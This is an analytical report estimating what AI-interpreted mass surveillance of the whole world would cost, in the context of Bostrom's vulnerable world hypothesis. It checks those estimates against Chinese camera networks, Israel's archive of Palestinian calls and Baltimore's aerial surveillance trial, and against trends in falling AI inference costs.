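The estimates leave out software development, management, protection against hackers, and the encoder that prepares pictures for the model, which would add about $7 at the sampled-image grade and $66 at the full-video grade.

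### Would less crime pay for it?

Bostrom argues that at $140 the system would plausibly be "a net saving", even without counting any catastrophe it prevented. If it worked as intended, it could nearly eliminate many forms of crime, and governments could spend less on police, courts and prisons. People might also trust strangers more, which would help activities that mistrust now limits.

Suppose governments spend 1.5 percent of GDP, or about $1.9 trillion a year, on police, courts and prisons. Monitoring eight billion people at $140 each would cost $1.12 trillion, so it would have to cut that spending by about 59 percent to pay for itself. The sampled-image grade would need a cut of about 38 percent. Full video at $400 each would cost more than the entire $1.9 trillion, though lower losses for victims and savings on private guards would also offset some of the cost.

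The result depends on how rich a country is. The United States has a GDP of about $96,000 per person, so at 1.5 percent it spends around $1,440 per person on public order, and cutting that by a tenth would pay for the system. GSMA's handset figures imply a GDP of about $1,800 per person in sub-Saharan Africa. The same share there is $27, so even abolishing the police, courts and prisons would not cover the cost of the audio grade. The argument is therefore plausible for rich countries and almost certainly wrong for poor ones, at least in terms of public budgets.

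Detecting more crime could also raise spending before reducing it, because someone has to act on every correct alert. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crimes unit, receives roughly 4 million reports of suspicious activity a year and reads almost none of them, according to Complex Systems' *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*. Generating many more alerts would save nothing if they also went unread.

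Some savings depend on details that the cheaper grades cannot capture. Bostrom points out that the authorities would not need to break encryption, because the tag could record whatever people typed and read, which would help against fraud and other online crime. But in a picture of about 1,000 by 780 pixels, a laptop screen might be 300 pixels wide, too few for an email to be legible.

The essay *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* argues that constant surveillance would do great harm even in the most favorable case, in which well-meaning people run an effective, worldwide system that the public has voted for. Drawing on the legal scholar Neil Richards, it argues that people need privacy to form new or unpopular ideas, and that constant observation pushes them toward conventional ones. Trust might decline too, since trusting someone means less when a machine is checking on both of you. Bostrom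 mentions some of the same effects, including people becoming more guarded and bland because everything they do is recorded.

None of these effects appears in a budget, but slower growth could cost more than the hardware. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that a global surveillance state would hold back technology far more than safety required, because a stagnant society is easier to control. If annual growth were 0.1 percentage points lower, world output after ten years would be about 1 percent smaller. That loss would be as large as the entire cost of $140 per person, and it would keep growing. Nobody knows whether surveillance would slow growth, and the effect on trust that Bostrom describes could raise it instead.

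The most serious objection is that the system repays its cost only if the government also uses it against theft, assault and tax evasion, while Bostrom's main argument supports only the power to suppress acts that nearly everyone strongly condemns, such as destroying a city. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* expects this expansion, since the equipment would already be in place and extending its use would be cheap, and asks what would then keep a semi-authoritarian leader from using it against peaceful protests. FinCEN's database of suspicious financial activity reports is a small precedent, since immigration agents query it about a million times a year.

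Governments could buy part of the protection for much less. Bostrom mentions the option of tagging only "individuals of heightened concern". If 1 percent of the world's people wore tags, full video would cost $32 billion a year instead of $3.2 trillion. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* also suggests tracking who buys dangerous materials and screening people who work with them. Either approach works only if officials know beforehand which people or materials to watch, but the thought experiment is about a weapon that anyone could make from ordinary materials.

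### Is a share of GDP the right test?

One percent of GDP is a natural benchmark because governments already spend more than that on security. The world spends about 2.5 percent of GDP, or $3 trillion a year, on its armed forces. Full video would cost about the same, and the sampled-image grade would cost less than a quarter as much.

East Germany is a closer comparison. The Stasi had one full-time employee for every 180 citizens. If every country did the same and paid each employee its GDP per person, the payroll would be 0.56 percent of world GDP, or $88 per person, which is almost exactly the cost of the sampled-image grade.

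The Cold War also shows that frightened governments will spend trillions of dollars on security. Bostrom cites an estimate that the United States spent $9.3 trillion, in 2018 dollars, on nuclear arms during that period, and adds that the world spent well over $10 trillion. A monitoring system that cost $140 per person a year would reach $10 trillion in nine years. Cold War governments spread their spending over decades, but the world economy was much smaller then.

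Even an affordable surveillance system could cause economic and social harm. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) warns that rapid increases in defense spending can raise inflation, weaken public finances and crowd out social spending, which could cause unrest. Surveillance spending of the same size would carry similar risks, although the system would also help its operator detect unrest.

The burden would also be much heavier in poor countries than a worldwide average suggests. At $140 per person, the system would cost 0.15 percent of GDP in the United States and about 0.9 percent in China, but nearly 8 percent in sub-Saharan Africa. A government there that collected 15 percent of GDP in taxes would have to spend about half its revenue on monitoring. Universal coverage would therefore require a large transfer of money from rich countries to poor ones. If the United States and China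 paid for everyone, it would cost them about 2 percent of their combined GDP.

### When the public pays, or the ruler does not have to

The world already spends more than $140 per person a year on devices and connections that could be used for monitoring. Telecommunications companies take in roughly $1.5 trillion a year, or about $190 per person. IDC's forecasts imply another $640 billion of smartphone sales in 2026, or $80 per person. A government that used those phones for monitoring would not have to pay for the sensors or the connections.

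Making people buy and charge their own devices and pay for the data would cut the government's bill more than any plausible discount. The government's share would fall to about $2 per person at the location grade, $7 at the audio grade and $15 at the sampled-image grade. For full video it would be $140, which happens to be Bostrom's figure. People would pay the rest themselves as a kind of tax, which would be harsh for the roughly 3.5 billion who have no smartphone.

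People buy phones because they are useful, but few would buy a camera that only monitored them. Bostrom suggests that a tag could offer its wearer benefits or take the form of smart glasses, and that society might drift into full surveillance by adopting one convenience after another. Until then, the sampled-image and full-video grades would need either a law forcing people to wear cameras or a government that supplied them.

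Review could also become compulsory and unpaid. In one variant, Bostrom imagines sending each suspicious clip, with identities hidden, to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and forwarding it to the authorities if at least 10 of them think it deserves investigation. With one alarm per person per month and five minutes per clip, everyone would spend 100 hours a year reviewing clips, or about 16 minutes a day. This labor wouldn't appear in a public budget, but at $5 an hour it would be worth $500 per person per year, more than all the other costs of full video combined.

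Fines could turn surveillance into a source of revenue. *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026) predicts that automated systems will detect violations of every kind of rule and fine offenders at once, as speed cameras do for speeding. One $90 fine per person per year would pay for the sampled-image grade. A government that depended on the money would have a reason to keep finding violations, which conflicts with Bostrom's hope that crime would nearly disappear.

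A ruler who can seize chips and order people to work may not care about prices. Such a ruler would pay no rent after seizing 12 percent of the world's AI chips, but the economy would lose whatever those chips had been producing. The limits would then be physical, such as how many storage drives factories can make and how much data mobile networks can upload.

Leaving the system idle until an emergency would not save much either. Bostrom considers building the system in advance and holding most of its powers in reserve, because a dangerous invention might come with only days of warning. At the sampled-image grade, stopping the data, storage, interpretation and review would save about $31 of the $90. The other $59 pays for phones, cameras, charging and basic connections, which everyone would need from the first day. The government would also have to reserve the chips, or take them from their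 users at a few days' notice.

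## What existing surveillance systems cost and cover

Most of the prices used so far are round assumptions, which can be checked against three real systems. China runs the world's largest networks of public cameras. The Israeli army has stored millions of Palestinian phone calls. In 2020, police in Baltimore photographed much of the city from the air once a second in daylight. Published evidence suggests that none of these systems monitors a whole population continuously, because machines or analysts interpret only part of what the sensors record.

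### How many cameras China has

China publishes no official count of its surveillance cameras. The best-known figures come from IHS Markit, the firm behind the estimate of a billion cameras worldwide. It estimated that China had 176 million in 2016 and forecast 626 million by 2020, according to TechNode's *China to have 626 million surveillance cameras within 3 years* (2017). The firm's 2019 figures, reported by Security Today, imply about 416 million, so China would have had to add 210 million in about a year to meet the forecast. IHS Markit also later put the 2015 total at 210 million, more than its original figure of 176 million for 2016.

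Counts of the government's own cameras disagree far more. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, cites two figures for Skynet, a national project to install cameras in major public gathering places. A magazine of the state newspaper People's Daily gave 20 million cameras in 2017, while a separate report gives 600 million. The larger figure is close to IHS Markit's forecast for every camera in the country, so it may be that forecast repeated as a count. *China big brother watching everywhere not quite yet report says* (Chik) gives "at least 200 million" cameras for China as a whole.

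Manufacturers' figures don't establish how many cameras there are. A discussion on the trade site IPVM, *Number Of Video Cameras Sold + Hikvision Manufactured Number*, compares IHS's figure of 98 million cameras sold worldwide in 2017 with a claim by Hikvision, China's largest camera maker, that it produced more than 260,000 a day. That would be about 95 million a year, leaving almost nothing for its competitors. IPVM asked Hikvision to confirm the number and got no reply.

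### Installed, networked and analyzed

National camera totals include private cameras, such as those in shops, whose footage the police may never see. *Cameras and Software*, by the US-based online magazine ChinaFile, notes that many rankings of the world's "most surveilled" places count private cameras with no link to a police network. Local purchasing records are more informative. ChinaFile analyzed about 76,000 procurement notices that Chinese authorities issued between 2004 and 2020. The table combines its figures for two places with those that Ryan and colleagues collected for Pudong, a district of Shanghai with about 5.7 million people.

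| Place | Residents | Cameras | Residents per camera | Facial-recognition cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shawan county, Xinjiang, 2017 | 200,000 | 484 | 413 | Not given |
| Shawan county, planned | 200,000 | 4,791 | 42 | 70 |
| Xiqiao, Guangdong, 2019 | 300,000 | 1,400 | 214 | 300 |
| Pudong, Shanghai, 2021 | 5.7 million | 290,000 | 20 | Not given |

The fixed design described earlier needs ten cameras per person. Pudong has one for every 20 people, 1/200 of that density, and Shawan's plan had one for every 42, fewer than Chongqing was installing in 2011. These networks cover selected places. Under Xiqiao's plan, police would have had at least nine chances to photograph the face of a tourist climbing the local mountain, at points such as the bus station, a public bathroom and a hotel, and a tenth at the summit. Shawan planned to put 50 of its 70 facial-recognition cameras in mosques.

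Official claims of full coverage need the same caution. Officials in Shishan, a town near Xiqiao, wanted 9,900 cameras to reach "30 percent coverage" of its key public spaces, which implies that full coverage would take 100 cameras per square kilometer. A 4-megapixel camera with a 90-degree lens can capture recognizable faces on only about 15 square meters of ground, so 100 of them would cover less than 0.2 percent of each square kilometer. Narrower lenses would cover somewhat more. Chicago, one of the most heavily watched American cities, had 50 government cameras per square kilometer in 2018.

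Many networked cameras don't send video to the police. Pudong's "City Brain", an operations center that combines data from across the district, was connected to at least 290,000 cameras in 2021. In 2019, it shared just over 8,000 video channels with the police, according to a local news outlet that Ryan and colleagues cite. If both numbers are right, the shared channels equal about 3 percent of the connected cameras, though the numbers come from different years and one channel might carry video from several cameras.

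Even fewer cameras send video to software that can recognize people or behavior. Chongxin county in Gansu sought nearly 400 new cameras in 2019 and listed only five as compatible with facial recognition, three for the bus station and two for a temple. More of them could be compatible, since ChinaFile notes that such software works with any camera whose pictures are sharp enough.

Lack of computing power doesn't explain the gap. The small vision model described earlier could interpret one picture every ten seconds from each of 416 million cameras with about 315,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a sixth of what China appears to have had at the end of 2025. Connecting the cameras is harder. ChinaFile described an "unfinished patchwork" in which local governments built their systems separately and no single database held all the country's surveillance data, so a tracking system might lose someone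 who crossed a county line.

The authorities have kept working on it since 2020. DW reports that a researcher came across an unprotected test version of a police tracking system in Zhangjiakou, a city that hosted part of the 2022 Winter Olympics. The system contained real data, and DW describes it as part of an effort to combine separate sources into "holographic profiles" of people. Police can use even a patchy network to find people after the fact. Ryan and colleagues report that after the 2022 protests against Covid lockdowns, police visited the homes of protesters who had covered their faces and never dealt with an officer.

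### What Chinese governments paid

Shawan's plan has the clearest price. ChinaFile's *Budgeting for Surveillance* reports an estimated cost of 105.1 million yuan (about $15 million), or $77 per resident and about $3,200 per camera. The earlier estimate assumed $250 for a camera and its installation. Shawan's budget also had to cover software at the village, county and prefecture levels, three separate networks, and a platform to bring in video from hotels, schools, gas stations and shops, so cameras were probably a small part of the total cost.

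*China overhauls world's biggest surveillance network with advanced AI* (Olcott, 2026), a Financial Times investigation, found a simpler, less expensive purchase in the town of Yaodu in Sichuan, which had budgeted 900,000 yuan for 175 cameras with software to detect abnormal behavior. That is about $760 per camera, three times the assumed price. At Yaodu's price, the 80 billion cameras of the fixed design would cost around $60 trillion, nearly half of the world's yearly output.

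Spending per person is low because there are few cameras per person. ChinaFile found surveillance purchases in 2018 of 270 million yuan in Zhoukou, a city of 11 million people, and 127 million yuan in Beijing's Fengtai district, which has 2 million, or about $3.60 and $9.30 per person. Zhoukou's total nearly equaled its education budget for the year. Fengtai's was small compared with the almost 2 billion yuan spent by the district's police. Both totals are probably too low, because some purchase notices leave out money from private partners, and Shawan's listed a budget of zero.

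Olcott cites analysts' estimates that the authorities spent 300 billion yuan nationwide on hardware and installation for the first generation of these systems, in the mid-2010s. That is about $44 billion, or $31 per person, which comes to about $3 a year over ten years. The money would have bought about 58 million cameras at Yaodu's price or 14 million at Shawan's. Even at $250 each, it would have bought only about 175 million, well under half of the 416 million that IHS Markit's figures imply for 2019. Most of the rest presumably belong to businesses, landlords and households.

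Fixed cameras have lasted about ten years, as the earlier estimate assumed. One person familiar with Hikvision's business told Olcott that cameras from the mid-2010s need upgrading after years of humid, hot summers. Some local governments have struggled to pay for the equipment they already have. Hikvision pulled out of five contracts in Xinjiang in 2024 because of payment problems, according to a person with direct knowledge.

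### Large AI models on the footage

Until recently, Hikvision's system could retrieve footage automatically only if the police supplied a matching picture, a company executive told Olcott. In June 2025, the company announced a video recorder that accepts written descriptions and, it says, finds matching clips within seconds (Hikvision, 2025).

Searching this way is on-demand monitoring, since an officer has to know what to look for. But to return results within seconds, the system must process the recordings beforehand, so much of the computing happens whether or not anyone searches. Newer cameras also raise alerts automatically for erratic driving, gathering crowds, unauthorized entry or a person lingering by a bridge. These cameras meet the definition of real-time interpretation, but only for the places they cover and the few behaviors their makers chose.

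Nobody has published the number of cameras that use such models, but it is probably still small, judging by the budgets. The 12 tenders that Olcott reviewed ranged from just under 1 million to about 10 million yuan per district. At Yaodu's price, those budgets would buy about 190 to 1,900 cameras. A Hikvision salesperson said the AI models can cost up to three times as much as older equipment. Some police forces therefore keep their old cameras and replace only the servers that collect the video. The new servers can interpret the video on the spot, which also cuts cloud-computing bills.

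Police have adopted text models too. Ryan and colleagues report that Hangzhou added a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to its City Brain in February 2025, and that many police bureaus announced something similar that year. They think generative AI in these systems is at an early stage and warn that officials and vendors both have reasons to exaggerate. In *China's Security State Sells an A.I. Dream*, Wang (2025) describes a police technology conference in Beijing where it was hard to tell which products worked. A researcher told Wang that the products don't have to be very accurate to deter people from doing things the government might disapprove of.

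### Israel's archive of Palestinian calls

Israel's archive is the closest real counterpart to the audio grade. *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian, traces the idea to a wave of stabbings in 2015. Many of the attackers were teenagers unknown to the security services. Yossi Sariel, an intelligence officer who later led Unit 8200, the army's signals-intelligence agency, responded by trying to start what a subordinate called "tracking everyone, all the time".

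The unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of suspects. In late 2021, Sariel met Microsoft's chief executive and won support for a separate area on the company's cloud. Sources in the unit said the goal was to store "a million calls an hour". Lawfare reports that the unit concluded it lacked the infrastructure for a whole population's conversations and began using Microsoft's cloud for calls in 2022.

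Leaked documents suggest that by July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, which the Guardian equates with about 200 million hours of audio. Some of the data may belong to other army units. If all of it were calls by the roughly 5.5 million Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza, it would amount to 2.1 gigabytes, or 36 hours of audio, per person. Continuous monitoring at the audio grade would produce that much data per person in 12 days.

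The conversion to hours implies 128 kilobits per second, twice the rate of uncompressed telephone sound and eight times that of the audio grade. At 16 kilobits per second, the same space would hold 1.6 billion hours. This difference affects whether the unit reached its goal. A million three-minute calls an hour, around the clock, would total about 440 million hours a year. The archive would therefore hold less than half a year of calls if the unit stores sound at 128 kilobits per second, or more than three and a half years if it compresses the sound to 16.

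Neither storage nor transcription should have been expensive. The data would fit on 575 hard drives of 20 terabytes each, which would cost $230,000 at the price assumed earlier, or about $1 million with servers and a second copy. One H100 running the small transcription model from the earlier estimate could process nearly 8,000 calls at once. Transcribing 200 million hours would take about 25,000 chip-hours, or $50,000 in rental fees, although the model would have to handle Palestinian dialects and poor phone lines.

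Microsoft nevertheless expected the partnership to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. If that means $200 million to $500 million, the revenue would be $7 to $18 per Palestinian per year. At roughly 2 cents per gigabyte per month, renting storage for 11,500 terabytes would cost less than $3 million a year. The unit hoped to store ten times as much within a few years, which would cost about $28 million a year. Microsoft's forecast probably included computing and other services as well. One source told +972 Magazine that buying servers would have been significantly cheaper. Another said "cloud" and "Microsoft" were buzzwords that helped Sariel get a huge budget.

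The reports give more detail on how officers used the calls than on how many calls a machine interpreted. Three intelligence sources said the archive had helped in planning lethal airstrikes in Gaza. One officer said that when the army wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good enough reason, it looked there for an excuse. These uses were retrospective. An older system came closer to monitoring everyone in real time, because it rated how dangerous each text message it collected seemed.

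Several sources said that the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. It did not prevent the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, more than a year after the unit started storing calls on Microsoft's servers. That attack is an imperfect test of the system, because one officer's account suggests that the army gave Gaza less attention than the West Bank until the war. The archive also captures only phone calls, so people planning an attack can avoid it by talking in person.

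Microsoft said it had not known of any surveillance of civilians, and the army said the company was not storing or processing its data. Seven weeks after the investigation appeared, Microsoft cut off the unit's access. Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, report that Microsoft told Israeli officials the unit had broken the company's terms of service by storing surveillance data in its cloud. Renting storage had therefore exposed the unit to a risk of losing access, which the price per gigabyte does not reflect. Israel's justice ministry had warned in 2022 that foreign laws might force a cloud company to restrict its services.

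### Baltimore from the air

Baltimore tested the overhead cameras discussed earlier. *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department*, a 2021 decision by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit, describes the trial. From May to October 2020, a company called Persistent Surveillance Systems flew planes over the city with cameras that photographed about 32 square miles once a second. The contract limited the resolution to one pixel per person, so people appeared as dots. The planes were meant to cover about 90 percent of the city for 12 hours a day, during daylight, weather permitting.

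The planes achieved much less. RAND's *Preliminary Report Suggests Baltimore Aerial Investigation Research Pilot Was Associated with Small Improvements* (2021) reports that the trial began with one plane, added another after nearly two months and never used the planned third. The Baltimore Police Department's *Aerial Investigation Research (AIR) Pilot Program Mid Term Review* (2020) shows that weather and mechanical faults cut flight hours in four of the first 15 weeks. The company took 6.7 million pictures in all. Even if none overlapped, they provided only about 17 percent of the coverage needed to photograph the city's 81 square miles of land every second, day and night, for six months.

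The amount of data was modest. If each pixel covered a square 60 centimeters wide and compression left one bit per pixel, a picture took up about 29 megabytes. This is around 1 kilobit per second for each person in view, between the location grade and the audio grade. All 6.7 million pictures would fit on ten hard drives.

Analysts did nearly all of the interpreting. Between 15 and 25 of them worked in two daily shifts, following dots to and from the scenes of murders, shootings, armed robberies and carjackings. The company aimed to deliver a first briefing within 18 hours and a fuller report within 72. The trial contributed to about 200 cases, so each case took roughly two working weeks of one analyst's time. The contract allowed real-time tracking only in emergencies and at the police commissioner's written request.

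Analysts could not identify anyone from a dot in the aerial images, so they followed the dot until it passed a street camera or a license-plate reader. The Policing Project (2020), a group at New York University's law school that audited the trial, found that combining these sources allowed much longer tracking than the city had told the court. In one report, analysts followed a vehicle for three days and listed 11 places where it had stopped. The city had also promised to delete unused images after 45 days, but if the police asked for help with a crime and the planes had captured any relevant image, the company indefinitely kept all the imagery from the day of the crime.

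Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organization, covered the initial funding request of $3.69 million. For about 586,000 residents, that is $6.30 each for six months, or nearly $13 a year. Covering the whole city at all hours, at the same cost per picture, would raise the cost to about $75 per resident a year. The location grade costs $26 in the middle estimate. It also identifies each person and works indoors and at night, provided people keep their phones with them.

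RAND found that the planes supplied evidence for 10 percent of the crimes they were meant to help solve. Among cases that the police had not solved within a day, those with aerial evidence had a clearance rate 7 percentage points higher than similar cases without it. This suggests that the police may have solved 11 more serious crimes because of the trial, at about $335,000 each. In its preliminary report, RAND drew no conclusion about the program's overall effect, since criminals might have waited until dark, or the extra reports might have taken detectives away from other cases. Arnold Ventures also paid for the evaluation.

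A new mayor who opposed the program took office in December 2020, and the city ended the contract in February 2021. That June, the appeals court ruled 8–7 that looking at the data without a warrant violated the Fourth Amendment. It held that looking at the data was a search because it let the police deduce private facts from the whole of a person's movements. By then the police had deleted all but 14.2 percent of the imagery. The *Order for Expungement of Records* (2022) required them to delete the rest once every prosecution that relied on it was over.

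### Where the estimates differ from actual costs

The table lists each system next to the closest calculated grade. Shawan's bit rate is based on an assumed 1 megabit per second per camera, and its cost is the budget spread over ten years.

| System | Data per person | Cost per person per year | Closest grade | Data per person | Middle cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shawan's planned cameras | 24 kilobits per second | $8 | Full-video, ten fixed cameras each | 1 megabit per second | $850 |
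| Israeli call archive | 2.1 gigabytes in total | $7 to $18 | Audio | 63 gigabytes a year | $35 |
| Baltimore's planes | 1 kilobit per second while in view | $13 | Location | 0.25 bits per second | $26 |

The real systems cost less per person than the estimates because they cover so little of each person's life, but they cost more for the same coverage. Shawan would have paid 13 times the assumed price per camera, and Baltimore's planes would have cost about three times as much as the location grade and produced less useful data.

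Integration accounts for much of the excess cost in China. The estimates cover the price of a camera, a connection and a share of a chip, and assume that one operator designed the whole system. Local governments buy from different companies in successive campaigns, then pay again for platforms to connect the systems. A worldwide system would have to connect thousands of such networks or replace them. Central planning might avoid some of this expense, though Chinese projects already follow national plans and still ended up with systems that don't work together.

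Labor also costs more. The estimates are based on a few minutes of human review per alarm, with AI settling most alarms, whereas Baltimore's analysts needed about two weeks per case. Current vision models could probably follow a dot across a city much faster than the analysts did, but they could not have identified it any sooner if it passed no camera on the ground.

Costs can also be far lower than the estimates when people have already bought the sensors. Palestinians paid for the phones and calls that Unit 8200 recorded. Shawan's plan used private cameras, so the county paid only to connect them. Wang reports that a state-owned company won a contract of about $2 million to build profiles of mobile-phone users in Dongguan from their movements, deliveries and contact lists. Dongguan has more than 10 million residents, so the contract cost about 20 cents per person. That is a tenth of the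 $2 per person that a government would pay each year for the location grade if citizens supplied their own phones.

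## How falling inference costs change the answer

The sixth premise is that falling inference costs will close whatever gaps remain. Dwarkesh Patel forecasts that a given level of AI ability will get ten times cheaper each year, so interpreting pictures from 100 million American cameras would cost $30 billion in 2026, $3 billion in 2027 and $300 million in 2028. By the end of the decade, he says, it would cost less than remodeling the White House.

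Researchers have measured falls of about that size, though mostly for models that answer exam questions rather than models used to monitor people. The forecast also covers only interpretation. Buying, installing and running a fixed camera costs roughly $50 a year, as estimated earlier, so 100 million cameras cost $5 billion a year. That is more than Patel's annual figure for interpreting their pictures from 2027 onward. Patel can leave out the cost of the cameras because their owners already pay it. Whoever built a system for eight billion people would have to buy many of its sensors, and cheaper AI does little to lower their price.

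### How fast prices have fallen

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured the cost of running a model through a whole test rather than the price of a token. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged at the time, using archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They then estimated how that cost varied with the model's score and the date, which gives the yearly fall in cost for the same score.

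They focused on models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. Among these, the cost fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, and by a factor of 11.7 a year on practice problems for an American high-school math contest. The margins of error are wide, with a range of 2.4 to 11.5 for the science exam. On a test of software repair, they had so few models that the data fit anything from a slight rise to a 32-fold fall.

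Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of math, science and games. They found that it fell 47 percent a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In their main example, scoring 75 percent on GPQA Diamond cost 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 725-fold fall.

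The price in that example fell much faster than average because prices fall fastest for new abilities. Roodman and Bye estimate that prices fall 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that AI companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern when they grouped models by score. The cost of achieving the highest scores on the science exam fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of achieving the lowest fell only 1.7-fold.

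Much of surveillance requires only modest abilities that AI has long had, such as recognizing that someone is cooking or driving. The slower rates of cost decline therefore probably fit routine image analysis better than Patel's tenfold rate does. The faster rates fit the small share of work that needs a leading model, such as judging whether a series of purchases is part of a plot.

Other methods give much slower declines. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combines 21,024 list prices with benchmark scores to estimate how price depends on ability across the whole market. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price of a token from an equally capable model fell about 40 percent a year, with a range of 10 to 59 percent. The average list price rose slightly, so the entire decline came from new models that were more capable at similar prices. The ability-adjusted price did not fall in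 the first seven months of 2026, and the data were too sparse to establish that the price of a completed task fell.

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, sorted models by price and found that prices in the cheapest tier halved every 1.1 years, although this trend explains only about a fifth of the variation. Du also estimates that the model capability a dollar could buy rose about fourfold in 2024 but only 3.5 percent in 2025.

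| Measure | Times cheaper each year |
|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye, all scores | 13 |
| Roodman and Bye, two years after a model first reached the score | 4.7 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, math problems | 11.7 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, science exam | 5.3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, lowest scores on the science exam | 1.7 |
| Du, cheapest tier of models | 1.9 |
| Zhu, whole market | 1.7 |

A surveillance operator would look for the cheapest model that is good enough, so the first two studies come closer to measuring its costs than Zhu's index does. But newer estimates of this kind show slower declines. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score, and doubted that the fastest declines would last. Gundlach and colleagues think their figures are lower partly because they count the extra tokens that newer models use to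 reason, and partly because they leave out the market's first years.

### Where the savings come from

Four things make inference cheaper: chips that do more per dollar, smaller models with the same ability, more efficient software and thinner profit margins.

Cheaper chips are the best-documented source of falling inference costs. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys has grown about 49 percent a year since 2023, after inflation, with a range of 36 to 66 percent. This makes the same calculation about a third cheaper each year. The growth has come unevenly, with little change from early 2023 to mid-2024 and then a rough doubling in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

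To estimate the effect of profit margins, Gundlach and colleagues compared the whole market with open-weight models, which sell for close to what they cost to serve because any company can run them. The ratio of the two rates of price decline suggests that thinner margins cut the price of running the science exam by a factor of about 1.15 each year and the math problems by a factor of 2.5. In 2024, a16z also listed competition among hosts of open models as one reason for falling prices.

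After removing the effects of margins and better chips, Gundlach and colleagues found that inference costs still fell about threefold a year, which they attribute to algorithms. They do not separate the effect of smaller models from that of better software. Du's example of algorithmic progress is a DeepSeek model that has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, which cuts the arithmetic 18-fold.

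An operator that rents chips and runs an open model doesn't pay AI companies' profit margins, so it gains nothing when they shrink. It would still benefit from better chips and algorithms, which together would cut the cost of inference by a factor of about 4.5 each year if both trends held for vision models. At the sampled-image grade, that cost would fall from $13 per person to $2.90 after one year and 64 cents after two. Patel's figures work out to $315 per camera in 2026 and about $3 in 2028. That forecast is therefore physically plausible, though part of the fall would come from AI companies giving up profit.

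### Whether the trend holds for video

None of these rates was measured on vision or video tasks. Zhu's data exclude models that generate images, audio or video, and the tests used by Gundlach and colleagues and by Roodman and Bye cover science, math, programming and games. Zhu also cites an OECD index that covers several kinds of model. The index fell about 80 percent between March 2023 and January 2025, or 2.4-fold a year.

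Video researchers sometimes use figures for falling language model costs to predict the cost of video models. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), a paper on models that generate video, cites Epoch AI's range of 9-fold to 900-fold as a reason to expect cheaper video models.

*Why Is Video Still So Expensive?* (Steunou, Tevissen and El Yacoubi, 2026) reviewed 125 papers on making video interpretation more efficient. It found that researchers tested their methods under such different conditions that it is hard to tell where the cost comes from or which method works best, and that few reported energy use. Without standard tests repeated over several years, nobody can calculate a trend like the one for exam questions.

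Measurements suggest that the computing needed to turn pictures into tokens, which is done by an encoder, will be harder to reduce than the rest of video interpretation. Cutting the number of tokens afterward saves work for the language model, but *Training-Free Inference Acceleration for Video Large Language Models* (2026) notes that it doesn't save the computing the encoder has already done.

*V-JEPA-LM* (2026) shows how large this effect can be in tests of several small models on 32-frame clips. An existing 2-billion-parameter model turned each clip into 8,192 tokens and needed about 64 trillion operations, 23 trillion of them for the encoder. A new model of similar size used 1,024 tokens. Its language model needed one twelfth as many operations, but the total fell only 3.7-fold, to 17 trillion, because the encoder still needed 14 trillion.

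The same measurements support the earlier chip counts. The existing model processed a clip in 159 milliseconds, which is about 40 percent of an H100's rated speed with 16-bit numbers. The chip counts assume the same percentage of its rated speed with 8-bit numbers.

Limited evidence also suggests that video understanding can get cheaper as quickly as text. On hour-long videos, the small Alibaba model described earlier scored within four points of a version that used 24 times the computing, and its successors did considerably better within a year. If they gained more than four points, the computing needed to match the larger version's score fell roughly 24-fold. This evidence comes from one company and one test, and the larger version was only slightly better than the small one.

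### The two parts of the bill

The yearly cost per person after *t* years is

cost = *I* / *r*<sup>*t*</sup> + *E* / *s*<sup>*t*</sup>

where *I* is the present cost of inference, *E* is the cost of everything else, and *r* and *s* are the factors by which each gets cheaper every year. Patel's forecast is the first term with *r* equal to 10.

Suppose inference costs $315, at Patel's list price, and everything else costs $60, roughly the cost of phones, cameras, charging and basic connections at the sampled-image grade. If inference gets ten times cheaper each year and nothing else changes, the total falls from $375 to $92 after one year and $63 after two. After that, cheaper inference can save at most another $3.

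The table repeats the calculation with slower rates and with the middle estimates from the itemized bill, in which the operator rents its chips.

| Inference + everything else | Yearly fall in inference cost | Now | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $315 + $60 | 10-fold | $375 | $92 | $63 | $60 | $60 |
| $315 + $60 | 5-fold | $375 | $123 | $73 | $63 | $61 |
| $315 + $60 | 1.7-fold | $375 | $249 | $173 | $128 | $101 |
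| Sampled-image, $13 + $77 | 10-fold | $90 | $78 | $77 | $77 | $77 |
| Sampled-image, $13 + $77 | 1.7-fold | $90 | $85 | $82 | $80 | $79 |
| Full-video, $133 + $266 | 10-fold | $399 | $279 | $267 | $266 | $266 |
| Full-video, $133 + $266 | 1.7-fold | $399 | $346 | $314 | $295 | $283 |

Falling inference costs would save a buyer at list prices more than four fifths of the bill within a few years. An operator that rents its chips could save at most 14 percent for sampled images and a third for full video. Even if inference were free, full video would cost $266 per person, almost twice Bostrom's threshold.

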